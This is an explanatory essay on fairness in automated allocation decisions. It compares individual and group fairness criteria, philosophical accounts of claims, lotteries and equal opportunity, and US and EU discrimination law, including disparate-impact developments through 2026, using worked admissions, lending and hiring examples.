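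A college can't avoid it by being cautious. Suppose half the admissions committee thinks group A's scores are 100 points too low, and the other half thinks they are accurate. If the college used the smaller of the two distances for each pair of applicants, as Ilvento suggested for arbiters, an applicant from A with 1500 would be at distance zero from two applicants from B, one with 1600 and one with 1500, so the two from B would need the same chance of admission. The applicant from B with 1500 would also be at distance zero from an applicant from A with 1400, who would be at distance zero from an applicant from B with 1400, and so on down the scale. If there were applicants at each of these scores, someone with 1600 would have no better chance than someone with 1000.

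People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whom a college should admit. Friedler and colleagues describe one college that wants the students who have achieved the most, another that looks for innate potential, and a third that wants to admit social classes at about equal rates. A student from a bad school may know less mathematics than her rivals. Her low score is then an accurate measure of achievement for the first college but a misleading measure of potential for the second. "We're all equal" can therefore be a belief that groups are equal or a decision to treat them as equal.

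Binns notes that egalitarians disagree about whether people should benefit from their natural talents, and about whether someone who gives up a good salary to care for others should bear the cost. Two committee members could therefore agree on exactly how much of a gap comes from talent and still want different metrics. Binns is right that this disagreement doesn't require either of them to choose an individual measure over a group measure. But they still disagree about a principle, and whichever metric they use will favor one view over the other.

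### When nobody may adjust the metric

The conflict is hardest to avoid when the metric is fixed. Suppose a regulator requires the college to measure similarity by raw SAT scores alone, and the two groups' scores still range from 1000 to 1400 and from 1150 to 1550. The Lipschitz condition then requires that applicants with equal scores have equal chances, regardless of group. Suppose also that the college never gives an applicant with a lower score a better chance than one with a higher score.

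Under these rules, parity requires the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission. A higher score can increase an applicant's chance or leave it unchanged. Any increase benefits everyone above the score where it happens, and for every score in the range, a larger share of B than of A is above it. Each increase raises B's admission rate more than A's, so the rates can be equal only if the chance never increases.

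The bank with four scores avoided this problem because half of each group scored below 0.5, so it could raise the chance at that score without favouring either group. When one group is behind at every score, no such score exists. The college must then choose between a lottery that ignores scores, unequal chances for people with equal scores, and unequal admission rates. Benítez-Peña and colleagues are right about cases like this one, because only a trivial rule, such as the lottery, satisfies both requirements.

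A college may be unable to change its metric because the law forbids adjustments by race or sex, or because a regulator has fixed the metric to stop colleges from changing it whenever they dislike the results. If the college adds 150 points to A's scores only because that number equalises the admission rates, any adjustment that parity requires will count as fair under its metric, and the applicant from B who was refused with 1440 will have no separate standard to appeal to. The college could defend a 100-point adjustment much better if it came from a study of the test questions done before anyone had compared the admission rates.

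## Which equality an automated allocation owes people

The group B applicant whom the college refused with a score of 1440 could complain that it admitted someone with a lower score. She could also say that 1440 was good enough for a place, whatever anyone else scored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this distinction to Joel Feinberg, who wrote in 1974 that what a person is due sometimes depends on how others fare and sometimes doesn't. Her first complaint is comparative, meaning that someone else was treated better without good reason. Her second is non-comparative, meaning that she got less than she should have, even if everyone else got the same. Some people call only comparative complaints a matter of fairness and treat the others as a matter of justice.

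### What a comparison can't detect

The Lipschitz condition and statistical parity only compare how people or groups are treated, so a decision that wrongs everyone equally, such as a college rejecting every applicant, can satisfy both. Checking true outcomes only partly solves this problem. A lender satisfies equalised odds if, in each group, it refuses 40% of the applicants who would repay and accepts 40% of those who would default, but the refused applicants who would have repaid are still denied loans they deserved.

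People can demand more for themselves than accuracy. A borrower may object that no human considered her case or that the bank won't explain its refusal. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to correct errors and decide how to act. A bank could give two identical borrowers the same chances and explain its decisions to neither. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a driver who speeds to reach a sick relative in hospital. A system that fines everyone over the limit treats all drivers alike, but this driver objects that it can't take his reason into account.

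The same mistake can support both kinds of complaint. Suppose several borrowers called Jamila happened to default, so a lender's software marks down everyone with that name. A reliable applicant called Jamila can complain that the lender misjudged her and that it lent to Janet, who has the same payment record. The Lipschitz condition supports her complaint about Janet if the metric ignores names. According to the encyclopedia, Creel and Hellman don't think an arbitrary rule like this is wrong in itself. They object when every lender uses the same software, because Jamila then can't borrow from anyone. An auditor who checks one lender at a time won't find out how many people every lender turns down.

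### Fair predictions and fair allocations

Lending software typically predicts whether an applicant will repay, then applies a rule to decide whether to lend. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that the prediction and the decision can go wrong in different ways and need separate tests. In one illustration, a model estimates that someone who earns $35,000 and has never paid late has a 14.8% chance of default. The bank lends to anyone below 30%, so she gets the loan. The 14.8% estimate can be judged for accuracy, but the 30% cutoff can't, because it is a rule for deciding whether to lend.

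Beigang describes two employers to show that the prediction or the allocation can be at fault on its own. The first believes that women can't work hard and marks down a female applicant for it, but she is so much better qualified than her male rival that she still gets the job. The prediction is biased, though the job goes to the right person. The second employer has correctly found that people settle in faster if a parent works for the company, so it prefers them. Few non-Christian applicants have such a parent, because many are children of recent immigrants. The prediction is accurate, but equally talented and hard-working people don't have the same chance of a job.

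Beigang tests an allocation by asking whether, if the predictions were perfect, it would distribute the good according to the traits that ought to matter and not according to those that ought not to. This test clarifies the dispute between Hardt and colleagues and Kusner and colleagues over perfect predictions. A perfect forecast of who will repay is unbiased as a forecast, but a bank that lends by it may still be distributing loans according to who had well-paid parents.

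The same prediction can also be acceptable for one use but not another. If a risk tool wrongly marks more Black than white defendants as likely to reoffend, that seems unfair when a court uses the tool to jail people, but not when a city uses it to offer them helpful services. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Long's view that a fair decision-maker gives equal weight to the harm errors do to each group, which may require different cutoffs. Suppose wrongly releasing a defendant does 3 units of harm, and wrongly jailing one does 1 unit in a rich group and 2 in a poor group, whose members are more likely to lose their jobs. A court that minimises expected harm will jail rich defendants whose risk is above 25% and poor ones whose risk is above 40%. This violates individual fairness under a metric based on risk alone, but a metric that included the harm of a mistake could allow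 it.

### Whether an equally informative score is already fair

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven statistical criteria and concludes that only calibration could be necessary for a predictor to be fair. In his example, 20 people in each of two rooms hold coins labelled with their true chances of landing heads. In room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. About ten coins should land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal.

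The best possible predictor uses the label as the score and predicts heads whenever it is above 50%. It predicts heads for 12 people in A and 10 in B, which violates parity. Among people whose coins land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 30% in A and 40% in B, which violates equalised odds. Yet it plainly isn't unfair to anyone on the basis of their room. The predictor does satisfy calibration, and Hedden thinks there is a good reason to require it. If a score of 70% meant a 70% chance of repaying in one group and 50% in the other, a lender who relied on it would treat people differently because of their group.

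On this view, an equally informative score already treats like cases alike, and any remaining disparity comes from society or from what people do with the score. Hedden compares this to a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. A city could exempt poor drivers, but it would do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. He accepts that such a remedy is sometimes politically impossible, and that changing the predictor may then be right even though it was fair.

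The coin example is convincing against the group criteria, but borrowers don't come with labels as the coins do. The labels provide a similarity metric that nobody could dispute, and the scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition under it. Calibration protects real people only weakly, because a bank can achieve it by giving everyone their group's base rate. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Lily Hu adds that a score calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, won't be calibrated for every other group they belong to unless it is perfect. So the score doesn't mean the same thing for everyone. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* tentatively suggests that violating calibration should sometimes be allowed when base rates differ.

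Vredenburgh (2022), in *Fairness*, agrees that calibration expresses the idea of treating like cases alike, but gives it much less importance. A more accurate score may rely on patterns that unjust institutions produced. Vredenburgh argues that fairness has no value without just institutions, so other values of justice should come first where those are missing. This priority is easier to defend than the claim that fairness has no value in such places, because even in a very unjust society, a borrower has a complaint against a bank that refuses her a loan because of her month of birth.

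Others reject a strict division of labour in which engineers are responsible for accuracy and policymakers for justice. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that predictions themselves can be just or unjust. They object to a model that works less well for a disadvantaged group if its makers could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that fairness is a property of the prediction and the decision rule together. That fits the 2012 proposal, since the Lipschitz condition constrains people's chances of an outcome and not just their scores.

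### Equal opportunity for a university place

If the allocation matters as well as the prediction, a university needs a view about which traits should decide who gets in. Philosophers usually discuss this as equality of opportunity. Formal equality of opportunity requires the university to consider everyone and to judge them only by relevant qualifications. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity also requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their family's wealth or class. Broader views, which luck egalitarians often hold, also correct for unequal natural talent, since nobody chooses it.

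Suppose three applicants have worked equally hard for an exam marked out of 100. Omar scores 80, but 10 of those marks come from private tutoring. Beth is as talented as Omar but has no tutor, and scores 70. Carla is less talented than either of them, also has no tutor, and scores 62. If a gap of 100 marks is a distance of 1, the three views produce these metrics.

| View | What the metric counts | Omar and Beth | Beth and Carla | Omar and Carla |
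|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Exam marks | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Rawls | Talent and willingness to use it | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Broader | Effort and choices | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An advantage of the formal view is that the university can observe what it counts. Applicants know what to prepare for, and those who get in can probably do the work. But the formal view lets Omar's parents buy him a better chance. It also fits the Lipschitz condition poorly, because people who hold this view normally want the best-qualified applicant to get in, and the condition would let the university give Omar the same chance as Carla or a worse one.

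Rawls's principle fits better. It requires equal prospects for equally talented and motivated people, and a distance of zero between Omar and Beth gives them the same chance of admission. If talent and motivation are equally common in every social class, and the university selects only on them, its acceptance rates will also be the same for every class. The main difficulty is that the university doesn't know how many marks tutoring added to each applicant's score. If tutoring adds 10 marks on average, but between 2 and 18 for individual students, subtracting 10 from every tutored applicant will penalise some by up to 8 marks too many. Rawls was also concerned with the institutions of a whole society. Better schools would help Beth more than a corrected score at 18, which gets her a place but doesn't teach her the mathematics that Omar learned from his tutor.

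On the broader view, Carla is no more responsible for her talent than for her parents' income. But its metric gives all three applicants the same chance, and few people would want a medical school to ignore ability. Effort is just as hard to isolate because, as *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out, circumstances affect people's incentives to try. A university that rewards hours of work may therefore again reward family background. Roemer's proposal to group students by their mothers' education addresses this problem. Someone who holds the broader view could also let universities select for talent and ask the state to tax the higher salaries that follow, much as Hedden's city keeps its congestion charge.

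### Claims and lotteries

The three views help decide whose case for a place is stronger, but not what to do when several people have a good case and there aren't enough places. The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness addresses this problem. Broome defines a claim as a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to that person, and not only because doing so would be beneficial overall. Need, merit, a promise or a debt of gratitude can each create a claim. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment.

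In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller stresses that fairness in Broome's theory is purely comparative. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair. It would still be wrong, because there is a separate requirement to satisfy claims, and here that requirement outweighs fairness. Similarly, if a college rejects all its applicants and their claims are equal, it treats them fairly but fails to give them what it owes them. This supports the reply, which Fleisher had doubted, that such a college is unjust but not unfair.

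Since the doctor shouldn't waste the kidney, one patient will get it and the other won't, which is unfair to some degree. Tossing a coin reduces the unfairness by giving both the same chance, but Broome calls this a surrogate for satisfying the claim, so a lottery is always second best. The Lipschitz condition is less demanding. For two identical people, it requires only equal chances, even though only one of them will get the kidney.

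Broome extends the argument to unequal claims. If a patient with an exactly equal claim should get an equal chance, it would be strange to give no chance to one whose claim is very slightly weaker. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) gives an example in which one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has a 49% chance. If the chance of survival determines the strength of their claims, a weighted lottery gives them the kidney with probabilities of 51% and 49%.

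The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can produce very unfair results. One patient may need a medicine to stay alive while another needs it only to save a finger, and the second patient might win. Broome could reply that the doctor should treat the dying patient because other considerations can outweigh fairness. But this doesn't fully answer Hooker, who thinks the result would be unfair and not merely harmful. Other critics doubt that anyone can calculate how strong a claim is. Jain and colleagues answer that every way of allocating scarce goods requires some such calculation, and a regulator who sets a similarity metric certainly has to make one.

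How well the Lipschitz condition fits Broome's lottery depends on how one measures a difference in chances. Suppose two people have claims of 0.2 and 0.1 on one good, so the weighted lottery gives them chances of two-thirds and one-third. If the metric is the difference between their claims, they are 0.1 apart. Under statistical distance, the condition then forbids the lottery, because their chances differ by one-third. The relative measure D∞ fits much better. If the metric is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their claims, they are 0.69 apart, and one chance may be up to twice the other, as in the lottery. At any finite distance, D∞ also forbids giving one of them a chance and the other none. So under both Broome's theory and this version of the condition, a stronger claim shouldn't completely override a weaker one. But Broome also wants the stronger claim to have the better chance,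 whereas the condition would accept a coin toss.

### Randomising what algorithms hand out

Most institutions that use predictions rank people and take those at the top. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, uses Broome's theory to argue that such cutoffs are sometimes unfair and that a lottery would be fairer. Jain and colleagues add a reason that doesn't depend on the theory: predictions are often too uncertain to justify a strict ranking. They propose giving some places to the people at the top and holding a weighted lottery for the remaining places. If 1,000 people apply for 250 places, for example, the top 125 get places outright and the next 250 enter a draw for the other 125.

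They tested this on Swiss data about 78,294 unemployed people who had received no help, 44% of whom were still out of work a year later. A hypothetical programme could help a quarter of them and was meant to reach those who would otherwise stay unemployed that long. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right only 63.3% of the time, averaged over three kinds of model. Filling half the places by lottery lowered this by 0.8%. The loss was small partly because the predictions were poor, so people near the cutoff differed little in their actual risk.

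Another version uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the draw. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the data. They helped everyone whom all 11 models put in the top quarter, and held a weighted draw among those whom only some models put there. Someone chosen by four models had a weight of 4/11. With one kind of model, the draw covered 32% of the places and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. A draw of the same size among people near the cutoff lowered it to 63.7%. Holding a draw where models disagree is a sensible response to Eva's point that equally accurate models can treat the same person differently.

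Lotteries also help people like Jamila, whom every employer can reject when they all use the same software. Over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor, HireVue. If three employers each interview the top quarter of the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interviews. If each employer instead picked a quarter of the applicants at random, 42% would get none. Employers wouldn't accept a completely random draw, but a partial lottery could also help. In simulations by Jain and colleagues, one that lowered expected success by 2% reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

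A partial lottery can still give applicants with adjacent ranks very different chances. In the university example, the 125th applicant is certain of a place, those from the 126th to the 375th have roughly an even chance, and the 376th has none. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) objects that a tiny change in a reviewer's score can then make a large difference, which is the arbitrariness that randomising was meant to remove. It requires that small changes in scores change the chances of selection only a little. The university could lower the chance steadily from 100% around the 125th applicant to zero around the 375th, so that each step down the ranking reduces it by about 0.4 percentage points. This requirement is very close to the Lipschitz condition, although its aim is stability under small changes in one applicant's score.

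The case for lotteries doesn't apply to every decision the Lipschitz condition covers. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a defendant is due a correct verdict whatever happens to other defendants. A court that convicted two similar defendants with equal probability would satisfy the condition but wrong them both. Ordinary loans are less clear. A bank with money to spare doesn't have to ration loans, and it is debatable whether it owes anyone a loan.

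### Questions outside a single decision

Dwork and colleagues described their approach as local. It concerns one institution's handling of one kind of decision, and they accepted that many such fair decisions might not produce a just society. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks this limitation affects the whole field, and argues that comparisons between people have displaced other questions of justice because such comparisons suit so many parties. Computer scientists get a tractable problem, lawyers get a link to existing law, and companies get a demand they can meet with technical adjustments.

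In the main example, COMPAS, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit, even if journalists had found no racial disparity in its errors. Defendants would also still have had little chance to challenge their scores. In hiring, vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool predicts job performance. One video interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background, and a tool like that could still satisfy parity. Employers also use such tools mostly for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres. No fairness measure for a single system can detect this concentration, but the complaint about it is still comparative, so the problem is less comparison itself than the narrow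 range of people being compared.

Narayanan also objects to treating the supply of a good as fixed, as every lottery does. Suppose a city has $1 million for grants of $1,000, and three-quarters of the applicants are in need. If the city spends $200,000 on a model that raises this share to 90% among recipients, it has money left for 800 grants, which reach 720 people in need. If it instead chooses recipients at random, it can give 1,000 grants and reach about 750. Neither individual nor group fairness involves this calculation.

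Narayanan concludes that the public should decide how far a company must correct for past injustice, and that definitions of fairness matter little to that decision. This undervalues what comparisons have achieved, since by Narayanan's own account public scrutiny of bias helped change Facebook's advertising system and British police software.

Some philosophers ask instead how a decision relates to earlier wrongs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deborah Hellman argues that anyone dealing with a victim of injustice has a moral reason not to carry that injustice forward. Nadia is less likely to repay a loan because her employers underpaid her. A bank that refuses her compounds the wrong, even if its prediction is accurate and it treats everyone with her income the same way. Benjamin Eidelson focuses on the harm to society when decisions like the bank's help keep wealth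 and poverty divided along lines such as race.

These reasons can apply to different people. If a spiteful manager had underpaid only Nadia, Hellman's reason would still apply, but Eidelson's would not, because there would be no pattern across a group. If a drought had impoverished everyone in group B and nobody was to blame, Eidelson's reason would apply but Hellman's would not. A regulator could act on Hellman's reason by placing Nadia at distance zero from someone who earns the $65,000 she should have earned. The Lipschitz condition would then require the bank to give both women the same chance of a loan, even though Hellman allows other considerations to outweigh her reason, such as the harm to Nadia of a debt she can't repay.

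## Equal treatment and equal outcomes in discrimination law

Discrimination law has its own versions of equal treatment and equal outcomes, and they limit how a bank, an employer or a college may use a similarity metric. For example, if groups A and B are races, a US bank that places Nadia at distance zero from a better-paid applicant in A because of her race will probably break the law, however good its reasons.

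### Treatment and impact

In US employment law, both ideas come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes more of one group than another without sufficient reason.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without it. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026),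 a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, sets out the steps of a claim. A worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and "consistent with business necessity". If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

European Union law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on a protected ground such as sex or ethnic origin, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify indirect discrimination if the rule pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike (2020), in *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, expect most discrimination by algorithms to be indirect,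 because it is usually an unintended side effect of training. They think the source of the bias will largely determine whether an employer can justify it. Justification will be harder if the model learned from biased records than if groups of applicants really differ in a relevant quality. A court therefore has to decide from evidence whether the groups really differ, a question that Friedler and colleagues answered by assumption.

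Applicants seldom have that evidence. EU discrimination law generally gives them no right to see the data or the model just because they suspect discrimination. Data protection law gives people access to data about themselves and lets authorities audit and fine companies, but Hacker and colleagues note that these authorities are short of money and sometimes technical skill.

### The four-fifths rule

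Suppose 500 white and 500 Black applicants take a firm's online test, and 300 of the white applicants (60%) and 210 of the Black applicants (42%) pass. The firm interviews everyone who passes. Under a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 42/60, or 0.7, so the firm fails. It would have met the rule if 240 Black applicants had passed, while statistical parity would have required 300.

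Because the rule compares only acceptance rates, it can miss large differences in refusal rates. If 99% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants had passed, the ratio would have been 0.81, high enough to satisfy the rule, even though Black applicants would have failed twenty times as often. The relative measure D∞ would reflect this difference because it compares the probabilities of every outcome.

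A firm that fails the four-fifths rule hasn't necessarily broken the law. If its test predicts job performance well and no equally good test has a smaller gap, it can legally keep interviewing 60% of one group and 42% of the other.

### Why the legal and formal ideas don't match

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* pairs group fairness with disparate impact and individual unfairness with disparate treatment. Mougan Navarro's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), instead puts both statistical parity and individual fairness under disparate treatment, because an auditor can check them without knowing true outcomes. It puts equal opportunity under disparate impact.

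Neither scheme fits the law well. Disparate treatment depends on the reason for a decision, and similarity is at most evidence of that reason. A lender who chooses among creditworthy applicants by month of birth violates the Lipschitz condition, but Title VII and the lending laws don't prohibit discrimination by month of birth. Conversely, a college may satisfy the condition under a metric that rates a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, and still commit disparate treatment.

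Disparate impact differs from statistical parity because an employer can justify a gap between groups by showing business necessity. This defence is closer to a similarity metric, since it depends on whether the differences between people that the employer acts on matter for the job.

EU law comes closer to individual fairness. Hacker and colleagues match individual fairness with equality before the law, which Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. But the Court of Justice reads that principle more broadly. In *Chatzi* (2010), which concerned parental leave for a mother of twins, it held that authorities may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. The Lipschitz condition covers only the rule against treating comparable situations differently. The rule against treating different situations alike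 resembles Eva's inverse condition.

### When the metric reads race

Dwork and colleagues rejected fairness through blindness because the same facts can mean different things in different groups. A metric that corrects for this has to use group membership, so changing an applicant's recorded race can change her chance of a place. A court is likely to see that as disparate treatment, and is even more likely to see fair affirmative action that way, because it applies a different procedure to each group.

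The Supreme Court made such methods much harder to defend in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), when it struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that counted race in favour of some applicants. A racial classification must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Court found the universities' aims too vague to measure, called categories such as "Asian" too broad and objected that the programmes had no end point. It still recognised an interest in remedying specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination. A general finding that adversity lowers a racial group's SAT scores by 100 points on average is unlikely to qualify, so a US college could not safely add 100 points to every member's score.

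The Court did let colleges consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if they tie it to her character or abilities. A metric could therefore count a hardship that a particular applicant describes, but this doesn't correct a test that underestimates a whole group.

The 2023 case concerned the Constitution and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that Title VII's ban on disparate treatment by employers protects members of majorities and minorities equally. A white applicant who is denied a job because of a metric that uses race can sue under the same standard as a Black applicant.

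### Designing and auditing a rule, or deciding a case

A firm might use race only while it builds or checks its formula. It could choose the formula using a metric that takes race into account, then apply the formula to applicants without considering their race. A regulator could also use such a metric to audit the formula, since Dwork and colleagues allowed the metric to include data the classifier never had.

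There is some legal support for treating this differently from using race to decide a case. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate-impact claim. But Hacker and colleagues read the decision as more lenient towards changes made while an employer is designing a test. They find a similar distinction in EU law, where the Court of Justice gives employers more freedom before they first rank the candidates (*Badeck*) than afterwards (*Marschall*), when any re-ranking must take each candidate's circumstances into account.

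One reason for the distinction is that a change made after the results are out deprives identifiable people of something they have earned. Before the test, nobody knows who will gain from a change, and everyone then faces the same formula. Group data can also reveal errors in a blind model that would otherwise go unnoticed. Coots and colleagues needed borrowers' race and sex to discover that the lending platform overestimated women's risk.

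The main opposing argument, made by the Office of Legal Counsel, is that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Suppose the firm replaces its test with one that 255 applicants from each group pass. At least 45 white applicants who would have passed the old test now fail, and it makes little difference to them whether the firm changed the questions or the scores. Hacker and colleagues also doubt that the distinction between the two is justified, because adjusting scores has an exactly known result, while a redesign can overshoot.

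The purpose argument is less settled than the opinion suggests. The opinion relies in part on Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy. It also keeps employers liable for arbitrary barriers that exclude one group more than another, and finding those barriers requires counting people by group.

The dispute now extends to whether the government should collect demographic data on workforces. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the annual workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to stereotype and discriminate. Former commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical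 tool for uncovering patterns of discrimination. Both effects are possible, but Title VII already prohibits employers from misusing the data, and a pattern of discrimination may never reach a court if nobody records it.

### US disparate-impact law in December 2026

Title VII still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing that rule. An executive order of April 2025 told all agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the order also told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard. By December 2025 the EEOC was reportedly ending its disparate-impact investigations (Smith 2025, *Compliance Roundup*). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) records that the agency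 also removed from its website a 2023 document encouraging employers to check AI tools for adverse impact.

The changes go further under Title VI. The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations in December 2025, and the National Law Review lists Interior, Transportation and Agriculture among the departments that followed. The Education Department did the same for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Private plaintiffs can't bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI (McGuireWoods, 2025), so where an agency repeals its rule, nobody can enforce the standard under that statute. The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact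 For Discrimination Cases*.

The central document for employment is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which concludes that Title VII's disparate-impact rule is unconstitutional as the EEOC has applied it, because it pushes employers towards racial quotas. According to the opinion, the rule can survive only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. An employer would then need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job related unless someone showed otherwise. A plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap in outcomes, and that an alternative would work equally well at no greater cost.

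On this reading, the firm whose test passed 60% of white and 42% of Black applicants would nearly always win. Under the Uniform Guidelines, it would have to support the test with a validation study, which requires 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

The opinion's account of *Griggs* is strained, since the Court imposed liability there even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intent, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the company, but the Court said that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motive. In Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), two law professors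 reply that the opinion mischaracterises the standard of proof and misreads the statute. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that a group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion "legally flawed".

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the disparate-impact rule is constitutional. But in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited a results test in the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants the same limit for Title VII.

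The Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, may soon be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The government's agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In June, however, the government had renewed the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

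### Setting the balance to fit the law

Moving every group's scores a share θ of the way towards a middle distribution is one way to turn a legal standard into a number. Hacker and colleagues propose choosing θ so that the remaining gap is too small for a court to find indirect discrimination. EU law sets no fixed ratio for this, but the four-fifths rule can illustrate the calculation.

Suppose scores on the firm's test are spread evenly from 40 to 90 among white applicants and from 31 to 81 among Black applicants, and the pass mark is 60. The middle distribution runs from 35.5 to 85.5, so the method lowers each white applicant's score by 4.5θ points and raises each Black applicant's score by the same amount.

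| θ | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |
| 0.37 | 283 | 227 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 255 | 255 | 1.00 |

Setting θ to about 0.37 satisfies the rule. This moves scores by 1.7 points, so a white applicant with 61 now fails and a Black applicant with 59 passes. Hacker and colleagues would accept a higher θ when the scores may be biased, or when the decision concerns something as basic as housing or education. They would keep it low when the scores are reliable and less is at stake. They suggest that legislators or regulators could set the value in important areas.

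In US hiring, however, the firm could not use the method. Federal law prohibits adjusting individual test results by race in employment, a practice known as race-norming, so a firm that did this to avoid a disparate-impact claim would commit disparate treatment. In the EU, the obstacle is the *Marschall* ruling. Hacker and colleagues suggest relaxing it to allow automatic re-ranking if a person reviews the cases that raise special concerns, such as individual hardship.

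### A test that looks behind equal rates

Mougan Navarro's thesis proposes a test of equal treatment that examines how a model reaches its scores. It uses feature attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. Equal treatment requires these contributions to have the same distribution in every protected group. An auditor trains a second model to predict people's group from the contributions alone. If the second model does no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), there is no sign of unequal treatment. A higher AUC suggests that the first model relies on different inputs for different groups.

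This can expose a problem that statistical parity misses. Suppose a college adds exam marks to points for an applicant's postcode. Everyone in group A has 60 marks and 20 postcode points, while everyone in group B has 80 marks and no postcode points. Every total is 80, so any rule based on the total gives both groups the same chance. If the groups are equally large, then relative to the average applicant, the exam contributes −10 in A and +10 in B, while the postcode contributes +10 in A and −10 in B. The second model can therefore tell the groups apart perfectly. Group B's applicants did better in the exam but lost that whole advantage because of where they live.

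But the test doesn't show whether such a difference is wrong. The numbers could have been the same if the college had added marks for mathematics and music instead, and few people would object to that. The test is also stricter about outcomes than its name suggests. With Shapley values, a standard method of attribution, the contributions add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score. If the contributions have the same distribution in both groups, the scores must too, so passing the test implies statistical parity. The firm that judged everyone by one test and one pass mark would fail this fairness test, although it never looked at anyone's race and its conduct would not count as disparate treatment under US law.
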